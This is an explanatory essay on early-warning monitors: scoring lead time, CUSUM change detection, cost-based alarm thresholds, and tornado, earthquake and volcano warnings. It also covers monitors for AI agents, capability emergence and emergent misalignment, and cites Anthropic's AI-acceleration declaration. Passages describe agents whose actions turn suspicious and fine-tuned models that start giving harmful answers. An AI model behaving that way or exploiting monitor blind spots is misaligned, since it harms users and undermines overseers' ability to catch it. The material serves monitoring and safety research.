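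Lead time also depends on how the start of an event is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that one model's lead time and the share of its alarms that were correct both varied substantially with the definition of sepsis. A fair comparison of two monitors' lead times therefore requires defining the event's start the same way for both.

### When there is nothing to recognise early

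A more basic objection is that the start of a dangerous pattern may look just like the start of a harmless one. *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?* (Wu, Der and Keogh, 2021) illustrates this with speech. Software trained to recognise "cat" as early as possible will raise a false alarm at "catalog". Short words also turn up inside longer ones, and words with different meanings can sound the same, such as "flour" and "flower". The software could withdraw its alarm once the word is complete, but an early alarm is meant to trigger immediate action.

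Wu and colleagues argue that standard test data hide the problem because every clip is the same length and contains one of the patterns. They placed clips of people drawing a gun or pointing a finger between long stretches of random movement. An early-classification model then produced thousands of false alarms for every correct one.

Researchers had also rescaled many of the clips by each clip's overall average, which nobody can know until the clip is over, so even the early part of these clips contains information about the rest. When Wu and colleagues shifted the gun clips slightly, as if someone had tilted the camera by about two degrees, the accuracy of six algorithms fell from 87–95% to 59–71%.

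They also ask what an alarm is worth. If an accident at a chemical plant costs $1,000 and preventing it costs $200, at least one alarm in five has to be right. (Wu and colleagues put the limit at one correct alarm for every five false ones, but that would lose $200.)

In *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful*, Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021) reply that a good system weighs the harm of an error against the harm of delay. If "cat" is often the start of a longer word, the system learns to wait. They accept the criticism of rescaled data and recommend leaving such data out of benchmarks. They also agree that the system should wait for all the information when delay does little harm, as with some heart recordings.

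This reply supports the goal of early classification better than it supports the published results. A system can learn to wait only if harmless lookalikes appear in its training data about as often as they do in real life, and the neat clips don't meet that condition. A monitor for AI agents could have the same problem. An agent that opens a file of passwords may be starting a theft or a routine backup, and a test set in which half the cases are thefts would make the monitor's early alarms look far more reliable than they would be in use.

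### What a weighted loss does to a probability

Engineers can build the reward for catching events into training, rather than only tuning the threshold. *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection* (2025) does this with a training loss based on ERDE. Hammoud and colleagues prove that maximising a score like the sepsis one is equivalent to minimising a weighted count of errors, where each error's weight is the difference between the score for raising an alarm and the score for staying silent.

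A training loss is a penalty that the model learns to make as small as possible. A common one is the log score with its sign reversed. If the examples in which the event happens count $w$ times, the loss for an output $r$ is

$$-\,[\,w\,y\ln r + (1-y)\ln(1-r)\,],$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is the event weight again, so a well-trained model doesn't output the true probability $p$ but $q = wp/(wp+1-p)$. With positives weighted tenfold, a true 5% comes out as $0.5/(0.5+0.95) = 34\%$.

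If the weight is known and constant, anyone can undo it by dividing the odds by $w$:

$$p = \frac{q}{q + w(1-q)}.$$

Correcting for the weight turns an output of 34% back into 5%, and one of 90% into 47%. A weighted loss therefore does harm when somebody reads the 34% as the chance of danger, but not when people correct the output or use it only to trigger alarms. An alarm set at a weighted output of 50% is the same as one set at a corrected output of 9%.

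The correction fails when the weight depends on lead time, as it does in the sepsis challenge. The table compares the weight of an hour before or after onset with the weight of an hour for a patient who never develops sepsis.

| Time of the alarm | Relative weight | Output for a true 5% | True probability behind an output of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours before onset | 10 | 34% | 9% |
| 6 hours before onset | 20 | 51% | 5% |
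| At onset | 33 | 64% | 3% |
| 3 hours after onset | 40 | 68% | 2% |

An output of 50% could mean a 9% chance that sepsis will begin in nine hours or a 3% chance that it is beginning now. To undo the weight, a doctor would have to know how far away the onset was, which the monitor was supposed to help determine. Engineers can measure on new data how often sepsis follows an output of 50% and replace the output with that frequency. This restores calibration on average, but it can't separate the two kinds of patient.

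A model trained only to raise alarms may not output a probability that engineers could recalibrate. *Early Sepsis Prediction with Deep Recurrent Reinforcement Learning* trained a model to choose between raising an alarm and staying silent, with the challenge score as its reward. People can count how many of such a model's alarms are correct, but the count doesn't show how strong the evidence was for any particular alarm. A safer design is to train a model on an unweighted proper score and choose the alarm threshold separately. Engineers can then adjust the threshold without retraining the model when the relative harm of false and missed alarms changes or the monitor moves to a new hospital.

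### Language models trained to forecast

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models to forecast. The model tries different answers, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used the log score as the reward to train Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about news events a few days to several weeks ahead. The model produced four forecasts for each question, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the four.

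They then tested it on 500 new questions produced the same way and on 293 from Metaculus. They measured calibration error by sorting the forecasts into ten groups and averaging the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
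| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 22 points | 0.243 | 17 points |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 10 points | 0.198 | 6 points |
| Qwen3-235B, without this training | 0.211 | 19 points | 0.226 | 17 points |

Training cut the calibration error by more than half on both sets, and the small model overtook one seven times its size. The remaining error may be partly noise, because even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of about 4 points on 500 questions and 6 points on 293 if its forecasts were spread evenly across the ten groups. The measure also ignores the direction of each gap, so it can't show whether the remaining errors were premature overconfidence or excessive caution.

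Tests on past events can also give away the answers. Turtel and colleagues allowed the model only news published before each forecast, and used events that came after the end of its original training data. The short horizons of the generated questions also avoid the clue that Paleka and colleagues found in questions with distant deadlines. To determine the outcomes, Turtel and colleagues had a second language model search later news, and they discarded questions it couldn't settle with confidence. Journalists usually report an event that happens but may write nothing when it doesn't, so discarding these questions could have removed more Noes than Yeses and taught the forecasting model to give probabilities that were too high.

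Many reasoning models are trained with a simpler reward than the log score, one point for each correct answer. Suppose a model believes an event has a 20% chance. It should answer No, which earns 0.8 points on average. It earns the same whether it reports the chance as 1% or 49%, so the reward gives it no reason to be calibrated. Under the log score, it does best by reporting 20%. Turtel and colleagues didn't train a second model with the simpler reward, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the log score and how much from practice on real outcomes.

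A timeliness bonus would affect the two rewards differently. Suppose a correct early Yes earned five points instead of one. At a probability of 20%, Yes would then earn $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ point on average, and a model rewarded for correct answers should switch from No to Yes for any event it considers more than 17% likely. If the log score counted five times when the event happened, the best report would rise from 20% to 56%. Comparing the four forecasts wouldn't prevent this, because the outcome multiplies all four scores, and the gaps between them, by the same factor. A reader who knew the weight could convert the 56% back to 20%, but couldn't recover the model's probability from a Yes alone.

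Turtel and colleagues did not test a timeliness bonus, so the 56% is a prediction from the formula, not a measured effect on a language model.

Training on live events could favour early outcomes even without a bonus. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 questions a day and trains models on their own forecasts as the outcomes become known. If such a system used every question as soon as it resolved, its models would learn to forecast too high on unscheduled events because of the surprisingly-early bias. To prevent this, developers would have to hold back each question until its scheduled deadline.

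## How much reliability to give up for speed

A monitor that gives honest probabilities still needs an alarm threshold, and a lower threshold brings both earlier alarms and more false ones. For monitors that watch a stream of evidence, statisticians have worked out how much extra delay is needed to make false alarms rarer. How much delay to accept depends on the burden of responding and on how much more harm an early response prevents than a late one.

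### The statistical limit on speed

Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that studies how to detect a change in the pattern of data as soon as possible, when the time of the change is unknown, while rarely raising a false alarm. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the field to factory quality control. Shewhart's control charts raised an alarm whenever a single measurement fell outside fixed limits. Because they ignored earlier measurements, they could be very slow to catch a small change. Page's CUSUM (cumulative sum) method instead adds up evidence from successive measurements.

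Suppose software labels each action of an AI agent as suspicious or ordinary. About 20% of the actions look suspicious while the agent behaves normally, and 40% do once it has started to misbehave. After each action, a CUSUM monitor takes four steps:

1. It compares how likely the action is after the change and before it. A suspicious action is twice as likely after the change (40% against 20%), and an ordinary one is three quarters as likely (60% against 80%).
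2. It takes the natural logarithm of that ratio, which is +0.69 for a suspicious action and −0.29 for an ordinary one.
3. It adds the result to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, it resets to zero, so a long quiet period can't build up credit that delays a later alarm.
4. It raises an alarm if the total has reached a fixed threshold.

If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities of the latest observation $x_t$ after and before the change, the running total is

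$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right).$$

Starting from zero, a suspicious action, an ordinary one and two more suspicious ones take the total to 0.69, 0.41, 1.10 and 1.79.

Once the agent is misbehaving, the total rises by about 0.1 per action on average. This average is the information per observation, and its unit is the nat. Before the change the total tends to fall, but an unlucky run of suspicious actions can still push it over the threshold. Such runs become exponentially rarer as the threshold rises, so making false alarms ten times rarer means raising the threshold by about $\ln 10 = 2.3$ nats. If $\gamma$ is the average number of observations between false alarms and $I$ is the information per observation, then

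$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{I}.$$

Lorden proved in 1971 that no detector can do better than this once false alarms are rare enough, and Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal. Both results use what *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) calls a "worst-worst-case" delay, which assumes that the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the most misleading data.

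At 0.1 nats per observation, the formula gives a delay of about 69 observations if one false alarm is allowed per 1,000 observations, and about 46 if one is allowed per 100. The formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare. A closer approximation gives delays of roughly 35 and 16, but the difference of about 19 observations is still close to the formula's 23.

| Information per observation | Extra delay for making false alarms ten times rarer |
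|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 230 observations |
| 0.1 nats | 23 observations |
| 1 nat | 2.3 observations |

Greater reliability therefore adds more delay when the evidence is weaker. By the formula, accepting ten times as many false alarms cuts the delay from 69 observations to 46. Collecting 50% more information per observation cuts it by the same amount without adding false alarms.

Real monitors can be much slower than the theoretical limit. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) tested software that reads a language model's output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time to detect the start of a hallucination, a made-up passage. Itkin estimated that each token carries 3.5 nats of information, which implies a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens at one false alarm per 100 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of the hallucinations, with a delay of 11 to 13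 tokens for those they caught. With the misses included, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

Itkin attributes most of the gap to detectors that use less than a quarter of the available information. The limit may also be too optimistic, because the 3.5 nats come from a simple statistical model that Itkin found fits the data badly. Hallucinated passages last about 11 tokens on average, so even a successful alarm often comes as the passage ends. An answer has about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 tokens means more than one for every accurate answer.

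### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a response to a warning costs 1 unit. If the danger is real, responding now averts 16 units of harm and responding later averts only 6. If the only options are to respond now or not at all, responding is worthwhile when the probability $p$ that the danger is real satisfies $16p > 1$, which means $p$ must be above 6.25%.

Often there is also the option of waiting for better evidence. If waiting would reveal the truth, the decision-maker would respond later only if the danger was real, for a net gain of $6 - 1 = 5$. Responding now is then the best choice when

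$$16p - 1 > 5p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \tfrac{1}{11} = 9.1\%.$$

At a probability of 8%, for example, responding now gains 0.28 units on average, more than never responding but less than the 0.40 from waiting. If waiting had a 50% chance of revealing the truth, the threshold would be 7.4%.

| Harm averted by a late response | Threshold for responding now |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | 6.25% |
| 6 | 9.1% |
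| 11 | 17% |
| 15 | 50% |
| 16 (delay does no harm) | 100% |

Urgency lowers the probability threshold for this response, but not below 6.25%, even when a late response would be useless. The threshold also depends heavily on the estimates of harm. If an early response averted 8 units of harm instead of 16, the threshold would be 33%.

In these calculations, $p$ is the honest probability, and urgency affects only the threshold. Counting urgency in the probability too leads to bad decisions. Suppose a forecaster believes 5%, but a score with an event weight of 2 makes 9.5% the best report. A decision-maker with a threshold of 9.1% then responds and loses 0.2 units on average, when waiting would have gained 0.25. A benchmark's bonus for early alarms can cause the same mistake.

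Statistical theory supports this division of labour. Shiryaev studied a version of the change-detection problem in which the observer knows in advance how likely a change is at each moment. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that the best detector for this version computes the probability that the change has already happened and raises an alarm when that probability crosses a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces faster alarms without changing how the probability is calculated.

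### Why one forecast needs several thresholds

Earthquake alerts show that people who receive the same warning can face very different losses. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) imagined a system that instantly measures the size and location of every earthquake. Even this system would make many mistakes, because the shaking at a given place typically differs from the best prediction by a factor of about two.

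They simulated 10 million earthquakes for a user who suffers damage when ground acceleration exceeds 20% of gravity. The last two columns below apply their cost formula to two users, one whose preventable damage costs 100 times as much as the response and one whose preventable damage costs only twice as much.

| Respond when the chance of damage is at least | Damaging earthquakes with an alert | Alerts that are false | Loss avoided, damage costs 100 times the response | Loss avoided, damage costs twice the response |
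|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 8% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | −49% |

The first user does best with a low threshold. Responding at a 5% chance would avoid 80% of the loss, even though 79% of the alerts would be false, and the cost rule above would set the threshold even lower, at 1%. The second user would lose a lot of money by responding at a 10% chance.

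Getting under a desk takes little effort, but an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million. If an earthquake warning system inflated its probabilities to get people under their desks, it could also cause unnecessary reactor shutdowns. If it reports honest probabilities, each user can choose a suitable threshold for acting.

Low thresholds also give users more time to act. *The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018) found that users who accept alerts for weaker shaking get longer warnings on average. A user who waits until strong shaking looks certain may get the alert too late to use it.

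### When the recipient won't act on an honest number

Someone who distrusts the recipient of a warning may be tempted to exaggerate. Suppose an evaluator believes a danger has a 12% chance of occurring and thinks the regulator should act above 9.1%, but the regulator acts only above 20%. Reporting 30% would get the regulator to act.

Exaggerating the risk to prompt action may not work for long. Suppose an evaluator issues 100 warnings over the years, believing the risk is 12% in 80 cases and 30% in the other 20, but reports 30% every time. If those beliefs are well calibrated, the danger turns out to be real about 16% of the time. A regulator who keeps count will then ignore all 100 warnings, including the 20 that would have led to action if the evaluator had been honest.

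This argument depends on a track record, which may not exist for a warning about a unique catastrophe. In that case, exaggeration could save lives if the evaluator is right about the consequences and the regulator is wrong. But the evaluator could be the one who has misjudged them, and an inflated probability hides the disagreement from everyone else.

Disagreements about thresholds are often about who bears the losses. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) point out that closing the volcanic island of Whakaari in New Zealand mainly costs tour operators and visitors money. If no warning comes before an eruption, people on the island may die, as 22 did in 2019. An evaluator in a similar dispute can report a probability of 12%, recommend action anyway and explain which potential losses justify it. The regulator can then reject the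 recommendation and still trust the number.

Many people say they would act on a small probability, which eases another worry, that they would ignore honest forecasts when the probability is low. Ugarov (2023), in *Lives Saved versus Time Lost*, surveyed about 1,100 Americans on how they would respond to tornado warnings that gave a probability instead of a yes or no. In the online survey, 59% said they would take some protective action at a 10% chance of a tornado within ten miles. In the postal survey, 60% said they would act at 20%, the lowest figure offered. An ordinary tornado warning implies a chance of about 35%.

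About 95% of the answers were consistent, meaning people who would act at one probability would also act at every higher one. Ugarov estimates that giving probabilities would be worth $76 million to $139 million a year more than giving yes-or-no warnings, mostly because there would be fewer casualties. The questions were hypothetical, though, and Ugarov counts looking for more information as a protective action. The survey also didn't test chances of 1% or 2%, which matter more for AI catastrophes.

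### What happened when tornado forecasters became more cautious

The US National Weather Service has changed its alarm threshold in practice. It faced calls to reduce false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, including a deadly one in Joplin, Missouri. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, examined the records from 1986 to 2016 and found an abrupt change in 2012.

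| | Before 2012 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes with a warning in advance | about two thirds | about half |
| Average lead time of those warnings | 18.8 minutes | 15.6 minutes |
| Usual length of a warning | 45 minutes | 30 minutes |

The forecasters were about as good as before at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones, but they wanted more evidence before issuing a warning. Brooks and Correia calculate that when about 75% of warnings are false, as was roughly the case before 2012, cutting that share by one percentage point lowers the share of tornadoes detected by about two points. In the late 1990s, forecasters had instead lowered their threshold for issuing warnings, which brought many more detections and few extra false alarms.

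These numbers may overstate the harm done by the higher threshold. Most of the lost warnings were for weak tornadoes. Brooks and Correia also cite earlier research in which longer lead times reduced deaths only up to about 15 minutes, so the lost three minutes may have mattered little. Because forecasters shortened their warnings at the same time, the higher threshold can't account for the whole change.

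Until 2007, the official average lead time for tornado warnings included tornadoes without an advance warning as zeros. The average therefore rose for years as forecasters warned of a larger share of tornadoes, although the warnings came no earlier. Anyone who rewards monitors of AI risks for lead time should report it separately from the share of events they catch.

### How much crying wolf matters

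The case for the Weather Service's greater caution depends partly on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas of the United States that differed in the share of tornado warnings that were false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons says there is merit in reducing false alarms, despite the risk of missing a storm.

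Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found little sign that false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. They surveyed about 4,160 people in the southeastern states across four surveys. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, but the true figure in their counties was almost 90%. The actual local rate did not correlate with their guesses or predict whether they had taken protective action after a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted.

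These results don't rule out a crying-wolf effect. Nearly all the respondents lived in counties where most warnings were false, so their exposure to false alarms varied little. People may also misremember what they did. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to follow future warnings, but 38% said they would second-guess them.

Other research is just as divided. Lim and colleagues describe a national survey by Trainor and colleagues, in which people also misjudged the local share of false alarms but took less protective action where the true share was higher. LeClerc and Joslyn, by contrast, found that fewer false alarms didn't significantly improve compliance with winter weather warnings. Ardid and colleagues note that people keep evacuating after tsunami warnings even though many are false. False alarms made drivers less responsive in some driving-simulator experiments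 but not in others, according to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026).

The casualty figures from Simmons and Sutter are the most worrying evidence because they concern deaths and injuries rather than stated intentions. But if people don't know how often local warnings are false, it is harder to see how the false alarm rate could shape their behaviour, and some other difference between the areas may be responsible. A moderate effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

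Lost trust, like urgency, belongs in the threshold. Suppose a false alarm costs an extra $k$ units because people respond less well to later warnings. The threshold for responding now rises from 1/11 to

$$\frac{1+k}{11+k},$$

which is 13% if $k$ is 0.5 and 17% if it is 1. Even if each false alarm did as much damage through lost trust as the whole response costs, the best policy would still produce many false alarms. Missed events can also damage trust, which would push the threshold back down.

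### Getting speed with fewer costly mistakes

In the examples so far, a warning has led to either a full response or none. Adding a low-cost preparatory step can make the response both earlier and more reliable. In the cost example, suppose that preparing costs 0.1 units and raises the harm averted by a late response from 6 units to 12. For an AI developer, preparing might mean running extra tests and building safeguards before deciding whether to withdraw a model.

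If waiting reveals the truth, preparing gains $11p - 0.1$ on average. Preparing beats waiting without preparation when $p$ is above 1.7%, and the full response beats it only when $p$ is above 18%.

| Probability of danger | Best choice without the cheap step | Best choice with it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.7% | Wait | Wait |
| 1.7% to 9.1% | Wait | Prepare |
| 9.1% to 18% | Full response | Prepare |
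| Above 18% | Full response | Full response |

Preparing now begins at a much lower probability, while the more resource-intensive action needs about twice as much evidence as before. The advantage depends on preparing taking few resources and being easy to reverse. If it took 0.6 units, it would never be the best choice.

Graded alerts tell people which step is appropriate. Ardid and colleagues recommend following the example of fire-danger ratings, which call for more care on dangerous days without predicting that a fire is about to start, so a quiet day after a "high danger" rating doesn't look like a failed prediction. For earthquakes, *How low should we alert?* (Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom, 2022) recommends thresholds that limit most precautionary alerts to places where people will probably feel some shaking. Those people can at least tell that the alert was about a real earthquake.

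#### Confirmation by an independent signal

Suppose a danger is present in 1% of cases, and a test detects 95% of dangers but raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless cases. After one alarm, the danger has a 16% chance of being real, which is enough to justify preparing but not the full response. If a second, independent test of the same quality also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 78%. If it doesn't, the chance falls back to 1% and preparations can stop.

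A rule that required both alarms before any action would be slower and would miss almost 10% of dangers instead of 5%. Acting cautiously on the first alarm avoids much of this added delay and risk. When evidence arrives continuously, pooling the two signals is also better than waiting for each to cross its own threshold. Two independent streams with 0.1 nats each carry 0.2 nats together, which cuts the delay in Lorden's formula from 69 observations to 35.

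#### Warnings that expire

If a warning has an expiry date, it won't stay in force just because nobody wants to be responsible for withdrawing it. But the period it covers has to move forward with each renewal. In the opening case, the 20% chance of a crossing before the end of 2028 falls below 9.1% after about 14 months without news, only because the deadline is closer. The chance of a crossing within the next 24 months would still be 20%.

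Warnings that expire too quickly can switch on and off with every fluctuation in the evidence. Ardid and colleagues tested a remedy on past data from the Whakaari volcano. Their alarm started when a forecasting model's output passed 0.7 and ended only after the output had stayed low for five days. It was active on 118 of 1,645 days (7.2%) and gave a warning before the fatal eruption of December 2019.

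An eruption of Japan's Mount Ontake killed 63 people in 2014. Ardid and colleagues estimate that forecasts could have avoided about 90% of the preventable losses there, but with 40 false alarms. That estimate rests on a single eruption and assumes that officials would have acted every time. The model's output also shouldn't be read as a probability. They assume that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and a missed eruption at Whakaari costs $4 million on average, so the best threshold for a calibrated probability would be about 12.5%. The best threshold for the model designed for Whakaari was 0.89, so an output of 0.89 probably corresponds to a much smaller chance of an eruption.

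#### Agreeing on the response in advance

All these measures work only if people follow them when an alarm comes. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that false alarms create pressure to relax standards, while missed dangers let harm build up unseen. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance what would trigger a response and what they would do. If they agree on the thresholds before anyone knows which company an alarm will affect, they have less reason to argue about the probability when the alarm comes.

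## Early warning of dangerous AI capabilities

A threshold agreed in advance is of little use if nobody notices that a model is close to it. The earliest chance to notice is during training, while the model's abilities are still forming. Noticing then is difficult because a particular ability can appear suddenly even though the model's average error usually falls smoothly.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

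Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when small language models would learn induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. A model with this ability that has read "Ana Ruiz" once will predict "Ruiz" when it next reads "Ana". Researchers already knew that a simpler component, which looks back one token, forms first. Howe's rule raises an alarm when this component reaches a fixed strength and forecasts when induction will follow.

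Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random starting points. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier. A rule based on the model's overall error predicted just as well which runs would learn induction first, but it gave a median of only 50 steps' notice, so it was detecting the change as it happened.

Howe first forecast that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. This forecast passed two blind tests, in which Howe published the rule before training new models, and the interval contained 19 of the 20 events. But halving either the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step) or the number of examples per step more than doubled the gap between alarm and event. Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the event. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with a multiple,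 forecasting the event at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step number of the alarm. After an alarm at step 10,000, for example, induction should appear between steps 11,100 and 13,600. This version passed a third blind test, on five models.

To measure false alarms, Howe used models that never learn induction. Some trained on text without repeated patterns, and others had a single layer, which makes induction impossible. None of them set off the alarm. Howe then invented a language in which looking back one token was useful for another reason. The component formed in all ten models that couldn't learn induction, setting off ten false alarms. Requiring a partial improvement in copying at the same time removed the false alarms, and the median notice in that language was 1,900 steps.

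Howe's method looks for the rule that gives the longest notice among those that raise an alarm in at most 5% of the negative runs. The cap prevents a monitor from lengthening its notice by raising alarms on everything. The corrected rule raised no false alarms in 33 negative runs. That is encouraging, but a rule with a true false alarm rate of 9% would also raise none in 33 runs about one time in twenty. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% would take 59 negative runs without a false alarm.

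Tuning a monitor to avoid false alarms can also make it less reliable when the training method changes. In earlier experiments, the monitor that best avoided false alarms gave a median of 10,400 steps' notice under the usual training method. It lost that advantage when Howe changed the method, because it relied on features that the change disrupted.

These results come from very small models and one harmless ability. Howe acknowledges that, for the most advanced models, nobody knows the precursors of most dangerous capabilities, and that a developer trains each large model only once, with no blocked versions for comparison. Howe thinks the easiest part of the method for developers to adopt is a library of deliberately blocked runs.

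### When an early alarm counts as false

A second monitor is meant to detect emergent misalignment, which is closer to a real danger. Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task. For instance, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's internal activity had shifted along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking. Their monitor uses this shift to estimate the share of misaligned answers and raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds 6%.

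The test covered 36 fine-tuning runs of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 13 checkpoints in each run. The monitor missed only 4 of the 217 checkpoints at which the model was above 6%, and it wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 at which it wasn't. But it gave almost no advance notice. In the 24 runs where the model became dangerous, the first alarm came before that point in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four, for a median lead time of zero.

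All five false positives came in runs that later crossed the 6% line. If false positives had fallen at random among the safe checkpoints, the chance of this would have been under 1%, because only 95 of the 251 safe checkpoints were in those runs. Checkpoints from the same run aren't independent, so the true figure is somewhat higher. The monitor was probably detecting a change that was already under way.

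Those five alarms were wrong if they meant that the model was already dangerous, but right if they meant that it would become dangerous before the end of the run. A test that scores each alarm only by whether the model is dangerous at that moment counts every early warning as a false positive, so a monitor with a perfect score can't have any lead time. Tuning this monitor to remove those five false positives would have removed its only early warnings.

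The opposite mistake is to excuse every early alarm because the danger might still come. Two thirds of these runs eventually crossed the line, so an alarm on the first day of every run would have counted as right two thirds of the time. Howe's forecast avoids both mistakes by stating a period within which induction should appear. If the alarm comes at step 10,000 and induction hasn't appeared by step 13,600, the forecast was wrong, even if induction appears at step 20,000.

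Some alarms can't be judged. If training stops at step 12,000, nobody learns whether induction would have arrived in time. Howe keeps such runs apart from those in which the ability could never form. Similarly, a developer who stops a run because of an alarm may prevent the event that would have proved the alarm right. Counting that alarm as false would penalise the monitor for a useful warning.

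Nghiem and colleagues recommend their monitor as a lightweight screen to help developers decide when to run resource-intensive tests of behaviour. It would need recalibration for new models. With settings from the smaller models, the version they use for most of their results missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-parameter model. After recalibration on data from that model, it missed 16%.

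### Safety margins and precautionary triggers

Developers of the largest models mostly rely on tests at intervals, so they need to act before a test shows that a model has reached the dangerous level. How far below that level they should act depends on how fast models improve and how long safeguards take to build. Suppose a model's score on a test of dangerous skills can rise by 3 points a month, the company tests every four months, and safeguards take two months to build. After one test, the model could gain $3 \times (4+2) = 18$ points before the company runs the next test and builds the safeguards, so it should act at least 18 points below the danger level. If the score can rise twice as fast, the company needs a margin of 36 points, or it can keep the margin at 18 by testing every month.

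Developers can use a precautionary trigger when they are unsure what test results mean. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic switched on its "AI Safety Level 3" protections for its model Claude Opus 4. These protections are meant for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't concluded that Opus 4 was that capable, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. OpenAI gave much the same reason two months later when it treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" for biological risk.

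A precautionary trigger in effect reverses the burden of proof. Suppose tests leave a company 30% sure that a model is dangerous. If its rule is to act when it is 90% sure of danger, it does nothing, but if its rule is to act unless it is 90% sure of safety, it acts. The second rule lowers the alarm threshold from a 90% probability of danger to 10%. Neither company exaggerated the evidence in 2025, since both said openly that they didn't know whether their models were dangerous.

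Nobody can easily tell afterwards whether these alarms were correct, because safeguards that work prevent the harm that would have shown they were needed. Experiments that measure how much a model helps novices could settle whether the model is dangerously capable, but a company that has already switched on its safeguards has less reason to pay for these experiments.

### Anthropic's warning about accelerating research

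In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, based on what it expected from future models. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), one way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, so that a year brings two years' worth of progress at the old rate. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

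The documents Zinner compares show that Anthropic's position changed quickly. Some are versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Leading indicators point to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic may notice a significant acceleration only after it has happened |
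| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model doesn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on expected progress |

The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. The argument for including expectations is that evidence arrives late. A benchmark can show faster progress only after researchers have done the work and trained the models. If it takes a year of results to prove that the pace has doubled, the company will have made as much progress as it used to make in two years before it can respond.

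The nonprofit evaluator METR published an assessment five days before the declaration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

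If the main interval is a rough guide to probability, there was about an even chance that the pace had at least doubled. The observed evidence was strong enough to take a doubling seriously but not to establish one, which fits Anthropic's decision to base its declaration on expectations instead. METR's comparison also uses a slightly different baseline from Anthropic's policy.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Because progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power to test ideas. In a simple model that weighs these two inputs equally,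 researchers' work has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find.

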